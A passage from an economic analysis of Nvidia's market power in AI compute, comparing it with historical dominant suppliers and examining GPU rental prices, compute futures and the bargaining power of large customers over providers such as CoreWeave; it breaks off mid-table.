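He based the benchmark on a pattern in the data, that the typical yearly change in a firm's market share grows with the square root of that share. He therefore measured a leader's lead over a rival as the difference between the square roots of their shares. By this measure, a leader with 49% and a rival with 25% are 0.2 apart (0.7 − 0.5). Firms with 36% and 16% are also 0.2 apart (0.6 − 0.4), although the gap between them is 20 percentage points instead of 24.

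On this measure, Nvidia's lead over Google in new computing power fell by about a third, from 0.42 in early 2024 to 0.29 in April to June 2026, even though Nvidia's own share barely changed. How long the remaining lead would last depends on how much shares in this market fluctuate, and two years of rough estimates are too little data to measure that. Sutton's test is easier to pass than the tests of control, because a firm can lead a fragmented market with a 20% share and have no power over price.

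### Four inputs with one main supplier

The table compares three companies and one country, China, that each dominated the supply of an important input. China's rare-earth industry has many firms, but the state sets production quotas and decides who may export.

| Supplier | Peak share | Source of control | Years held | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | about 90% of US oil refining | Railroad discounts, buying up rivals | about 33, to 1911 | Share fell below 70%, then a court broke it up |
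| Alcoa | all US primary aluminium production | Patents, then cheap power and early expansion | about 50, to 1941 | Government-financed rivals |
| De Beers | nearly all rough diamonds | Mines, stocks and central selling | about a century | New mines sold outside its system |
| China | about 97% of rare-earth mining | Low costs, refining skill and state policy | over 25 | Mining share fell, but control of refining remains |

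Standard Oil began in Cleveland, where taking over the local refineries gave it a third of the national business, according to American Heritage. By 1878 it had about 90%. Macmillan's *John D. Rockefeller, Standard Oil, and the Trust* explains that railroads needed Standard's freight so badly that they gave it large rebates and even a share of what its competitors paid. In this extreme case of raising rivals' costs, a competitor that paid a railroad $1 to ship a barrel might be giving Standard 25 cents.

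Standard Oil controlled refining much more tightly than oil wells. New fields in Texas supplied new refiners such as Texaco and Gulf, and Royal Dutch Shell entered after the United States repealed a protective tariff in 1909. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* puts the company's share of refining below 70% by the time the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1911. Cato, a think tank that generally opposes market regulation, uses the decline to question the need for the break-up. The decline also supports the view that single-firm control erodes, but it took three decades, and Standard was still dominant with nearly 70% of refining.

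Alcoa's patents expired by 1909, but no American competitor smelted aluminium until 1941. In a 1945 ruling, Judge Learned Hand observed that the company had repeatedly added capacity before newcomers could meet the growing demand. Lewis and Krishna's objection to pre-emption did not apply, because Alcoa could sell what its new plants made.

Aluminium also offers an unusually direct comparison between one firm and a cartel. According to Levenstein and Suslow, international producers formed six cartels between 1901 and 1931, and each lasted two to five years. Alcoa was the only American producer throughout this period. Tariffs helped protect it from imports, so having no partners to quarrel with does not fully explain the contrast. But the contrast is consistent with Eckbo's samples, where internal conflict was the most common cause of collapse.

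### De Beers and the diamond stock

Cecil Rhodes brought the main South African diamond mines under De Beers in 1888. Owning mines could not protect the company for long, because prospectors kept finding diamonds elsewhere. From the 1930s, its control depended increasingly on a central selling organisation that bought other producers' diamonds as well as selling its own.

Producers accepted quotas and sold through De Beers in return for a reliable buyer. About ten times a year, De Beers offered boxes of uncut diamonds to a limited number of approved dealers. It chose the contents and set the price, and a dealer who regularly refused a box risked losing access. De Beers therefore controlled who received diamonds even when other companies owned the mines.

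De Beers stockpiled diamonds when demand fell and sold them when it recovered. The stock also let it punish producers who left the cartel. Zaire began selling its diamonds independently in 1981. De Beers released similar low-grade stones from its stock, their price fell, and Zaire returned in 1983. Few other cartels can punish one member without lowering the price of everything they sell.

The diamond cartel lasted because De Beers could absorb new supply. When geologists discovered large deposits in Siberia in the 1950s, De Beers agreed to buy most of the Soviet Union's diamond exports, despite the Soviet government's hostility to South Africa. Levenstein and Suslow put the leading firm's share at nearly 100% in the 1880s and still at 80% in 1994. They date the cartel's first breakdown to about a century after it formed.

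Buying other producers' surplus diamonds was expensive for De Beers. At the end of 1998 it held diamonds worth about $4.8 billion, more than it had sold that year. At an interest rate of 10%, holding them would cost $480 million a year. Australia's Argyle mine had stopped selling through De Beers in 1996, and new Canadian mines sold part of their output independently. De Beers was therefore paying to support a price that also benefited producers selling independently. In 2000 it stopped trying to manage the world's supply and began to reduce its stock.

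Some of Nvidia's arrangements resemble this system. It decides which customers to supply first, and it has promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity until 2032. But diamonds keep for centuries, while accelerators lose value with each new generation and computing time can't be stored. De Beers could also control rival supply by buying the Soviet Union's diamonds, whereas Google has no reason to sell its TPUs through Nvidia.

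### Rare earths after 2010

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in products such as the powerful magnets in electric motors, wind turbines and weapons. Most are not especially rare, but separating them is difficult and polluting. The Mountain Pass mine in California was once the world's largest producer, but China undercut it and by 2010 produced about 97% of the world's supply.

China cut its export quotas for rare earths by about 40% in 2010. That September, during a dispute over a fishing boat, shipments to Japan stopped for roughly two months. Prices of several rare earths rose about tenfold by mid-2011. Manufacturers responded by using less and recycling more, while smugglers moved material out of China. Japan helped finance the Australian producer Lynas, and the Mountain Pass mine reopened under Molycorp.

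China's share of mining fell to about 60% by 2019, so by that measure its control eroded as the second view predicts. High prices had attracted new mines but did not last long enough to pay for all of them. Prices had lost most of their gains by 2013, and Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015, the year China abolished its quotas after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. China's mining share later recovered to about 70%.

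China's control over later stages of the supply chain was more important. It still refined about 90% of the world's rare earths and made a similar share of the strongest magnets. In April 2025, after new American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it had run out of magnets.

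In October 2025 China announced wider controls on rare earths that singled out uses in advanced computer chips, then suspended them for a year after talks with the United States. After fifteen years of warning, there were still too few refineries and magnet factories outside China. One reason is that rare earths make up a tiny part of a car's cost, so in normal times manufacturers had little to gain by paying more for another source.

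Private investors also had to worry that China would cut prices once a new plant opened, as Molycorp's failure suggested it might. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to guarantee MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass, a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for its main magnet metals for ten years. The guarantee shifts much of that risk to taxpayers.

AI accelerators differ from rare earths because they account for such a large part of a data centre's cost that buyers have a strong reason to develop alternatives even when supply is secure. EUV lithography and advanced packaging are more like rare earths. They add less to the cost of computing, but a shortage of either can stop accelerator production.

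### Memory and processors

Between 1998 and 2002, makers of DRAM memory chips secretly coordinated the prices they charged computer manufacturers. Samsung, Hynix (now SK hynix), Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty in the United States and paid a total of about $730 million in fines. Micron avoided a fine by cooperating with investigators.

The DRAM cartel lasted about four years, but it did not always control the price. Prices collapsed in 2001, while it was still operating. Large customers also suspected collusion. Levenstein and Suslow note that Michael Dell, whose company was a major buyer of memory, complained publicly in 2002 about cartel-like behaviour and said he would find more suppliers.

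Big buyers can weaken a cartel because each one offers a member a large reward for undercutting the others. But Levenstein and Suslow point out that big buyers may accept a cartel if they pay less than their smaller competitors. In the Dutch market for bitumen, a material for road surfaces, the largest road builders conspired with the suppliers to limit other builders' discounts. Nvidia could similarly tolerate expensive memory if AMD has to pay more.

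The shortage can explain the high margins of today's three HBM makers without any agreement among them. The 2001 collapse shows that memory prices can fall sharply when demand drops, even if the same firms still dominate the market.

Intel is a better comparison for Nvidia. IBM chose an Intel processor for its personal computer in 1981, and programs written for Intel's family of processors would not run on most others. For more than three decades Intel made the large majority of processors for personal computers, and by 2017 it had well over 95% of the market for server processors. AMD, which also had the right to make compatible chips, accused Intel of using rebates to keep customers from buying them. Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion to settle in 2009. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion the same year, though European courts later annulled the decision.

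Intel's own manufacturing problems hurt it most. Its 10-nanometre process arrived years late, while AMD moved its main processors to TSMC's newer lines in 2019. AMD's share of server processors rose from about 1% in 2017 to more than a quarter in 2025. Intel still sold most server processors, but its gross margin fell from about 62% in 2018 to 33% in 2024, so it failed the test of profit margin while it still led in market share.

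Nvidia is less exposed to that kind of mistake because it uses the same manufacturer as most of its rivals, but this also means it can't get ahead of them by having better factories. CUDA gives Nvidia stronger protection than Intel had. AMD's processors could run Intel customers' existing programs, so those customers could switch quickly once AMD's products improved.

Intel's history also shows that an input can lose importance while its supplier still controls it. Intel still led in server processors when AI developers began spending far more on accelerators. If a new way of building AI systems needed different hardware, Nvidia's accelerators could also become less important, whatever Nvidia's share of that market.

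### Which conditions favour long control

De Beers, Alcoa and Standard Oil are well known because they lasted. An attempt at control that fails in six months may leave no documents and go unstudied. Levenstein and Suslow warn that this biases the study of cartels towards successes, while samples from court cases contain only the cartels that authorities caught. Suppose 80 of 100 attempts fail after one year and the other 20 last 15 years. If only the successes leave records, the average life appears to be 15 years instead of 3.8.

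Control was less durable in less famous cases. The largest American sugar refiner's market share fell from 92% in 1892 to 25% in 1927. American salt producers repeatedly tried to fix prices in the nineteenth century, but each arrangement collapsed within a year or two because new producers could enter easily. Sutton's study avoids much of the bias toward long-lasting leaders because he selected industries for their complete data.

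The problem matters less for Nvidia than for a company still trying to gain control, since Nvidia has already passed the stage at which most attempts fail. But the conditions below are still only suggestive, because failed attempts may have met some of them too.

| Condition | Where it helped | Does AI compute meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Few substitutes | Alcoa, China | Yes for accelerators in general, only partly for Nvidia's |
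| Slow entry | Alcoa, China | Yes for memory, foundries and lithography, less so for chip design |
| Stocks that keep their value | De Beers | No |
| State backing | China, Japanese export cartels | Mixed |

Slow entry has the strongest support because it appears in both the cartel studies and the single-supplier cases. It favours ASML, TSMC and the memory makers more than Nvidia, because Google has already designed a competitive accelerator.

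The lack of a lasting stock would matter most in a slump. De Beers could buy surplus diamonds and hold them until demand recovered, whereas Nvidia's surplus parts would become obsolete.

State backing can help a dominant firm or its rivals. US export controls have helped Huawei at Nvidia's expense. Governments that consider AI compute strategically important may also pay for competitors that private investors would not finance, as the United States did with aluminium in 1941. Alcoa's first American rival, Reynolds Metals, was a customer that made aluminium foil. It feared a metal shortage and built its own smelter with a government loan. Nvidia's largest customers can afford to design their own chips without government loans.

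## Whether rented compute behaves like a commodity

Oil and aluminium are commodities because buyers don't care whose barrel or ingot they get. A commodity market needs a standard unit, many sellers and a price that everyone can see. In such a market, a seller that charges more than its rivals loses its customers, and the price settles near cost. If rented compute works this way, no provider can control it for long.

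### An hour on a graphics processor

Compute is usually rented by the GPU-hour, one hour's use of one graphics processor of a stated model, but the amount of work done in that hour varies. Silicon Data, a company that publishes rental price indexes, found that the real-world performance of rented Nvidia chips can vary by as much as 38%, according to the news site Transformer. Cooling, memory and the network between the chips all affect performance.

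Chips with the same processing power don't rent at the same price either. The H100 and H200 have the same processor, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. In late November 2026, an H200 rented for $6.53 an hour on an index from the price tracker Ornn, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. Six weeks earlier, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour on an index of deals at specialised clouds. The H100-equivalent is a useful unit for counting the world's computing capacity, but it has no single price.

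Small customers have many sellers to choose from. A sample of advertised H100 rents in October 2026 covered 34 providers, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A developer that wants tens of thousands of chips on one fast network has far fewer options, since five hyperscalers own most AI compute. In December Elon Musk said that rents were rising for large, well-networked blocks of chips and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. His company SpaceX rents out large blocks, so he had an interest in saying this, but his claim is consistent with large blocks having fewer sellers.

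Public prices cover only part of the market. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, says it believes that private deals between two companies carry most of the value. It also warns that dominant participants may have considerable power over prices. A compliance specialist points out in Kutler's *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?* (2026) that nobody has to report a deal. In EconoTimes' October figures, the median advertised H100 rent was $3.53, 29% above the $2.74 that customers of specialised clouds paid.

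### Why electricity is a closer comparison than oil

An hour of computing that nobody uses is lost, and the chip is an hour closer to obsolescence. Oil can be stored, so traders buy it when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, which keeps prices at different dates from drifting too far apart. Electricity, like computing time, is hard to store in bulk, and the CFTC cites it as a precedent.

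An installed chip costs little to run. With its share of the server and cooling, an H100 draws perhaps 1.5 kilowatts, which costs 12 cents an hour at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. A provider with idle chips gains from any rent above its running costs. When every chip is busy, the rent can rise until some customers stop renting. Most of a $2.74 hourly rent therefore pays for capacity, and that part can change quickly even if running costs stay the same.

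California's electricity market shows what can happen when capacity runs short. The state opened a competitive wholesale market in 1998, and its large utilities sold most of their gas-fired power stations to five companies, each of which owned less than a tenth of the state's generating capacity. Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak (2002) studied the result in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*.

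The researchers estimated each fossil-fuel plant's running cost, ranked the plants from cheapest to most expensive, and identified the last one needed to meet demand. In a competitive market, that plant's running cost sets the price. Cheaper plants receive the same price and earn what the researchers called competitive rent. The researchers attributed any price above the last plant's running cost to market power.

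Wholesale spending rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. Higher production costs accounted for 21% of the increase, competitive rents for 20% and market power for 59%, or about $4.1 billion. Prices had been close to competitive in the lower-demand months of the market's first two years. Scott Harvey and William Hogan objected that the simulations behind such estimates leave out start-up costs and operating limits, so real costs can be counted as market power. Including them could reduce the 59%, but they don't easily explain why prices rose above competitive levels mainly when demand was high.

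Suppose customers need 100 units of power, the market can produce 105, and one company owns 9 of those. Without that company, only 96 units are available, so it can charge what it likes for the last four. The dominant-firm formula for the Lerner index, L = s / (e + (1 − s)f), gives a similar answer. Suppose the company's share s is 0.09 and a 1% price rise cuts total demand by 0.1% (e = 0.1). If rivals can respond to that rise by producing 2% more (f = 2), the company's index is only 0.05. If they are already at full capacity (f = 0), it is 0.9.

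Market shares are therefore a poor guide to providers' power during a shortage. A specialised cloud with 5% of the market could matter a great deal to a customer who needs chips this month. But AI developers see the rent, and when it rises they can postpone a training run or, often, rent in another region. California's electricity market lacked this protection because most households paid a frozen retail price and had little reason to use less when wholesale prices soared.

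High rental prices alone don't prove that providers are holding chips back. No study has divided compute prices into costs, competitive rents and market power, as Borenstein and his colleagues did for electricity. One case from China looks more like a real shortage. In September 2026, a customer offered 100,000 yuan a month for each H100 server, well above an average of 82,500, and still couldn't find any, according to SMM's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*. A provider with idle servers would have had good reason to accept that offer.

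### H100 rents since 2023

No public index covers the H100's whole history, so the table joins several measures.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4.70 to over $8 | Market quotes |
| October 2024 | about $2 | Resale offers |
| January 2026 | about $2.03 | Estimate from the October 2026 price and Ornn's index |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Deals at specialised clouds |

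The first two rows come from Eugene Cheah, who runs the AI company Featherless. H100s were scarce in 2023 because developers rushed to follow ChatGPT and chip packaging limited Nvidia's output. Supply then grew quickly. Cheah also pointed to customers who resold reserved capacity they didn't need, and to smaller companies that adapted open models instead of training their own. In June 2025 Amazon cut its on-demand price for H100 servers by 44%.

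Ornn's index fell by roughly a quarter early in 2026, then rose strongly from May, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). By October, renting an H100 cost 35% more than in January, and renting an H200 cost 160% more, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more. Use of AI models had climbed steeply since the spring, which probably explains much of the rise. The H200's much larger increase suggests that customers were also paying for memory, the scarcest part of an accelerator.

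Rents for newer chips fell in November. SemiAnalysis reported that contract prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 dropped 10% that month. Cheah signed three- to five-year leases on Blackwell chips for up to 20% less than October's average, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*. At an event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. SpaceX cut its price for smaller Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12.

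The fall was uneven. In the week to 28 November, the B300's rental price fell 5.7% to $10.85 while the B200's rose 4.7% to $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). H100 rents also rose that week. A month of mixed prices is not enough to show whether the shortage has begun to ease.

### What shipping suggests about overbuilding

Cargo ship owners also rent out expensive equipment that takes time to build. *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2015) studies ships that carry goods such as coal, grain and iron ore. When ships earned a lot, owners paid high prices for used ships and ordered many new ones. Owners who bought during these periods later earned low returns.

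Greenwood and Hanson attribute this to two mistakes: owners expect strong demand to last longer than it does, and they pay too little attention to how many ships their competitors are ordering. If ten owners each see that the market needs ten more ships, and each orders five, fifty arrive a year or two later and rents collapse, even if the demand forecast was right. In Greenwood and Hanson's model, fairly small errors of this kind produce very large swings in prices and investment.

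The fall in H100 rental prices from 2023 to 2024 looks similar. A chip that was never idle would bring in about $41,000 a year at $4.70 an hour, but only about $17,500 at $2. Providers that had bought chips expecting the higher price earned much less than they had planned, even though demand for AI kept growing.

If compute follows the same pattern, the capacity that providers order while rents are high in 2026 will earn disappointing returns. Neoclouds alone expected to more than double their capacity during the year, and SpaceX plans to add more Nvidia chips in 2027. The memory shortage limits how far providers can overbuild for now, so the risk of overbuilding is greatest when memory makers catch up and chips ordered by many companies arrive together.

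A glut of compute should be shorter than a glut of ships, because a typical AI chip lasts three to six years, whereas a cargo ship can work for 25. But a two-year glut could take up half of a chip's working life, and the provider would still have to repay the money it borrowed to buy the chip.

### Futures on GPU rents

A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date. CME Group (2026), which runs the largest American futures exchanges, planned to launch two for GPU rents on 5 October 2026, one for the H100 and one for the B200. Both use Silicon Data's indexes of on-demand rents at providers other than the hyperscalers. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, about a month's use of one chip, and buyers can fix a price up to 36 months ahead, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*.

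The contracts pay out in cash rather than computing time. Suppose a developer buys an H100 contract at $3 an hour and the index is at $3.50 when the contract ends. The developer receives $365, which helps pay its higher rent. The payment won't cover the full increase if the developer's own rent rises by more than the index.

A rival exchange company, ICE (2026), announced in May that it would base futures on Ornn's index of spot prices, or prices for immediate use. Structured Retail Products reports that the contracts should cover Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips and its cheaper RTX 5090. ICE has given no launch date.

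American law bars exchanges from listing contracts that traders can easily manipulate. Each one-cent rise in the index adds $7.30 to the value of a CME contract, so a trader holding 10,000 contracts gains $730,000 if the index rises 10 cents. In a thin market, that trader could possibly move the index by overpaying for a few thousand GPU-hours. Don Wilson, whose trading firm DRW has invested in Silicon Data, says Silicon Data's indexes draw on many providers and are hard to manipulate. Andrawes Bahou, who runs the competing index company Compute Desk, told the CFTC that indexes of short-term rents are likely targets because they are based on so few deals.

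In September the CFTC extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November (정, 2026, *엔비디아 GPU도 원유처럼 선물거래⋯美 당국, 출시 연기*). On 4 November CME agreed to wait another 60 days, provided no other regulated exchange listed a similar contract in the meantime (金融界, 2026, *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年*). American trading is therefore unlikely to begin before early 2027.

The first market for compute futures opened in Europe. On 3 December 2026, Compute Desk (2026) and the company Perpetuals announced futures on a trading venue regulated in Cyprus. The contracts cover four Nvidia chips and use prices from private deals for reserved capacity, which is closer than on-demand rental to what large customers buy. The market is too new to show whether large providers will use it.

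### How forward sales can weaken a seller's power

Blaise Allaz and Jean-Luc Vila showed in *Cournot Competition, Forward Markets and Efficiency* (1993) that selling in advance can make sellers compete harder. Suppose two providers decide how many chips to rent out, and running the chips costs nothing. The hourly rent is $15 minus $1 for every 1,000 chips on offer. If both sell everything on the spot market, each offers 5,000 chips and the rent is $5.

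Now suppose the first provider can rent out some chips in advance at a fixed price. It no longer loses money on those chips when the spot rent falls, so it has less reason to keep its other chips off the market. The second provider expects the extra supply and offers fewer chips. The table shows the outcome when each provider that sells in advance chooses the most profitable amount to sell that way.

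| Who sells in advance | Rent per hour | First provider's hourly income | Second provider's hourly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $5.00 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Only the first | $3.75 | $28,125 | $14,063 |
| Both | $3.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |

Each provider gains by selling in advance when the other doesn't, but both lose when both do it. Each further round of advance sales lowers the rent, which is 15/(3 + 2N) dollars with N rounds and would be 65 cents after ten.

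The result depends on providers being able to see each other's commitments and having spare chips to offer. It can also reverse, as it does in the model in *Softening Competition through Forward Trading* (Philippe Mahenc and François Salanié, 2004), where sellers set prices for somewhat different products. Each seller buys its own product in advance, which gives it a reason to raise the later price, and customers pay more.

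Electricity markets offer some support for Allaz and Vila. *Vertical Arrangements, Market Structure, and Competition* (Bushnell, Mansur and Saravia, 2008) compares California with New England and a market centred on Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland. California's utilities bought most of their power at short notice, without long-term contracts, while many generators in the two eastern markets had already committed to supply customers at fixed prices. The paper estimates that prices in the eastern markets would have been far higher without those commitments.

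But a futures exchange may come too late to break up a single firm's control. Dennis Carlton's 1984 history of futures markets, which the CFTC cites, lists a large pool of potential traders and freely moving prices among the conditions for a successful contract. Crude oil futures took off in New York in 1983, after producing countries had taken oilfields from the few companies that once controlled the trade. On this argument, dispersed supply makes futures possible, and a dominant seller has little reason to help create a market that would weaken it.

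The planned compute futures fit this argument well, because CME's indexes leave out the hyperscalers and track the specialised clouds, where competition is already strongest. But Allaz and Vila's effect needs only advance sales, which don't have to go through an exchange, and providers already rent out much of their compute through private multi-year contracts. A provider that has leased 95% of its chips at fixed prices gains little from a higher spot rent, so these contracts probably limit its power more than exchange futures will. However, they don't add chips during a shortage, and a provider still has great bargaining power when a contract comes up for renewal.

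### What competition among providers means for Nvidia

A competitive rental market lowers providers' profits, but it doesn't by itself lower Nvidia's. Suppose a chip earns $40,000 in rent over its life, after running costs, and the building, network and financing cost $10,000. Competing providers will bid up to $30,000 for the chip. If the chip costs Nvidia $10,000 to make, Nvidia can collect the whole $20,000 surplus, and providers earn only an ordinary return.

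Competition among providers can help Nvidia, because a single dominant provider would add its own margin and buy fewer chips, as in Spengler's chain of monopolists. Futures could also help Nvidia by making lenders more willing to finance neoclouds that have no chips of their own.

A fall in rents is a greater threat. If a glut reduced the rent in this example by a quarter, to $30,000, providers would pay at most $20,000 for the chip. Nvidia's surplus would fall by half and its gross margin would fall from 67% to 50%, even if it lost no customers to rivals. An active rental market also helps customers compare Nvidia's new chips with its old ones.

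A rental market would limit Nvidia's power more directly if customers could buy a standard amount of computing and let the provider choose the chip. Nvidia's accelerators would have to compete with Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium on cost. The CME contracts, the Cyprus contracts and ICE's contracts with Ornn all refer to particular Nvidia chips. According to Kutler, ICE also plans futures with the compute exchange NATIVX on an index that adjusts for energy use. That index comes closer to pricing computing itself.

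## What studies of dominant buyers predict for compute providers

A large compute provider can depend on one customer for most of its income. Microsoft accounted for 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to the annual report quoted in *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*. A customer of that size can sometimes push rents well below what the computing is worth to it. How far it can push them down depends on the alternatives that the provider and the customer each have.

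### Why a sole buyer stops short

Suppose one company rents every GPU-hour in a market and pays all providers the same rent. At $2 an hour, providers offer 1,000 hours. Their supply elasticity is 2, meaning they offer 2% more hours when the rent rises 1%. To get 1% more hours, the company must therefore raise the rent by 0.5%, or one cent. It pays $20.10 for the 10 additional hours and another $10 because the first 1,000 hours now cost a cent more each, so the total cost of each additional hour is about $3.

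A buyer that values an additional hour at $3 therefore stops at 1,000 hours and pays $2. For the general result, let V(Q) be the value to the buyer of Q hours and w(Q) the rent that brings Q hours to market. The buyer's gain is V(Q) − w(Q)Q. It is largest when the last hour's value, v, equals its full cost:

v = w + Q × dw/dQ

Subtracting w from both sides and dividing by w gives the monopsony formula, in which η is the supply elasticity:

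(v − w) / w = 1/η

The input's value exceeds its price by 1/η of that price, where η is the elasticity of supply. If the price is $2 and the elasticity is 2, the markdown is $1.

The effect is weaker when there are several large buyers. A company that rents a fifth of the GPU-hours on the market pays the higher rent on only that fifth, so 1/η becomes 0.2/η if each buyer takes the others' purchases as given. The table shows the rent for a GPU-hour worth $3.

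| Supply elasticity | One buyer | Five equal buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.00 | $2.14 |
| 2 | $2.00 | $2.73 |
| 10 | $2.73 | $2.94 |

Five buyers of equal size, roughly the position of the hyperscalers, would do little damage to providers unless supply barely responded to the rent.

### Idle chips and hold-up

Supply barely responds to price once a data centre is running, because the owner of an idle H100 gains from any rent above its running cost of about 12 cents an hour. A sole customer could therefore push the rent almost down to that level without losing any hours of computing. Over several years supply responds much more, because providers that lose money don't replace their chips. A customer that expects to need computing in 2030 therefore has some reason to keep its providers in business.

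Suppose a provider must earn $1.80 an hour over a chip's life to cover all its costs. A customer promises to pay $2.50, waits until the data centre is running and then offers $1. If nobody else wants the capacity, the provider does better to accept than to leave it idle. Economists call this hold-up. A provider that expects it will not build, and both companies lose a deal that would have benefited them.

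The threat won't work if another customer would pay $2.40. Providers can also have leverage over buyers. An AI developer that has moved its data to one provider and tuned its programs to that provider's network may have to accept a steep price increase when its contract ends.

### Tobacco leaf and farm exports

Companies rarely publish what an input is worth to them, so researchers must estimate the markdown. Rubens (2023), in *Market Structure, Oligopsony Power, and Productivity*, estimated it for Chinese cigarette manufacturers, which bought tobacco leaf from about 4 million small farms. In principle, farmers could sell only within their own county. In 2002 the government ordered state-owned manufacturers that made fewer than 100,000 cases a year to close. The number of manufacturers fell from 340 in 1999 to 167 in 2006.

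The closures affected some local markets but not others, so Rubens could compare them. Leaf prices at manufacturers in the affected markets fell by 50% relative to the rest, while wages in the cigarette factories did not change significantly. Prices could have fallen because leaf had become less valuable to the factories, so he also estimated its value from their output and costs. The median manufacturer paid farmers half of what additional leaf added to its revenue. Between 2002 and 2006, the closures raised markdowns by an average of 37%.

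Ecuador's farmers do about as badly. *Unfair Trade?* (Zavala, 2022) uses customs and tax records to link 804 exporters with almost 50,000 farmers, who supplied 157 products from bananas to shrimp. For each dollar an exporter earned abroad, its farmers received less than 25 cents on average. Some of the difference reflects value that exporters add, so Zavala examined how much farmers' prices moved when world prices changed. Exporters passed on only part of each change, and the biggest buyers of a crop passed on the least. He estimated that farmers receive 51% less than their crops are worth to exporters, and that full competition among exporters would raise farmers' income by 77%.

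The gap is smaller for wages. *Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein, 2022) estimates that labour at the average American manufacturing plant is worth 1.53 times its wage, close to the ratio of 1.5 in the GPU example. But *Exploiting or Augmenting Labor?* (Rubens, Wu and Xu, 2026) shows that the usual ways of estimating markdowns from production data cannot separate them from differences in workers' productivity, so 1.53 is a rough estimate.

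A markdown of 50% would be far too pessimistic a forecast for compute providers. A data centre can serve customers on another continent, whereas the median farmer in Zavala's data sells to a single exporter, and Chinese tobacco farmers couldn't legally sell in the next county for a better price.

In one of his simulations, Zavala gave each crop market a new exporter that paid farmers the full value of their produce. Farmers' income rose by as much as 25%, depending on the new exporter's size, partly because the other exporters had to pay more to keep their suppliers. A new AI developer that bids for capacity can help providers in the same way, even those it never rents from.

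### Coal contracts and import prices

Coal is the closest of these settings to compute. Mines and data centres both require heavy spending before they earn anything, and both sell to a few large companies under contracts that last for years. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, examined 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities. The two sides committed to longer contracts when investments useful mainly within their relationship were more important. In the extreme case, a power station sits next to a mine and neither has another convenient partner, so a long contract protects both from hold-up.

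Companies that expect to work well together might invest more and sign longer contracts, which would produce the same pattern without any fear of hold-up. *Regulation and Contract Design* (Kacker, 2016) therefore examines the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act, which changed how utilities bought coal and took effect in a way that allowed a comparison between groups over time. The results broadly support the theory that specific investments shape contracts.

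CoreWeave protects itself with customer commitments, much as a mine does. Its main contracts initially run for one to six years and are "take-or-pay", meaning the customer pays whether or not it uses the chips. Such commitments provided 98% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, says the company signs customers before it invests, as CNA's *CoreWeave beats quarterly revenue estimates as AI demand defies growing doubts* reports.

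Still, a data centre is less tied to its customer than a mine is to the power station beside it, because another AI developer can usually take over the chips if one wants them. The risk of hold-up therefore depends on demand for the chips, whereas a mine's risk comes from its fixed location.

The best guide to prices is research on trade between companies that both have some market power. *Two-Sided Market Power in Firm-to-Firm Trade* (Alviarez, Fioretti and colleagues, 2023) uses US customs records to compare what one foreign supplier charged different American buyers for the same product. Buyers paid less when they took a larger share of the supplier's output, and more when the supplier provided a larger share of their inputs. The paper estimates the American buyers' bargaining power at about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, four times that of their suppliers.

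Alviarez and colleagues also model suppliers whose costs rise as they produce more. They found that when the 2018 tariffs reduced American orders, suppliers in continuing relationships absorbed about 30% of the tariffs, mainly because producing less lowered the cost of their last unit. Compute is an extreme case because one more hour on an idle chip costs so little.

### What to expect in shortage, balance and glut

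A simplified version of this bargaining model has a floor, the least the provider would accept, and a ceiling, the most the customer would pay. If the customer has 80% of the bargaining power, the rent settles 20% of the way from the floor to the ceiling:

rent = floor + 0.2 × (ceiling − floor)

The table applies this to a GPU-hour worth $3 to the customer, in a market where the normal rent is $2.

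| Condition | Floor | Ceiling | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage | $2.90, which the next customer in the queue would pay | $3.00, because nothing else is available | $2.92 |
| Balance | $1.90, after the cost of finding another customer | $2.10, after the cost of moving to another provider | $1.94 |
| Glut | $0.12, the cost of running the chip | $1.00, another provider's offer | $0.30 |

The customer is an equally tough negotiator in all three rows, so their alternatives explain the whole difference in rent. Market share matters mainly because it affects those alternatives. A provider can easily replace a customer that rents 2% of its chips, but replacing one that rents half of them could take months even in a healthy market.

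In a shortage, even the largest customers should get little or no discount, and providers should be able to demand payment in advance. In a balanced market, large customers should win modest discounts, and providers should insist on long contracts before building. A glut should hurt providers most when contracts come up for renewal. Rents would fall towards running costs, and customers with a right to cancel would use it to demand better terms.

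### The customers behind CoreWeave, Nebius and Oracle

CoreWeave's filings show how much it relies on its largest customers.

| Period | Largest customer's share of revenue | Second-largest |
|---|---|---|
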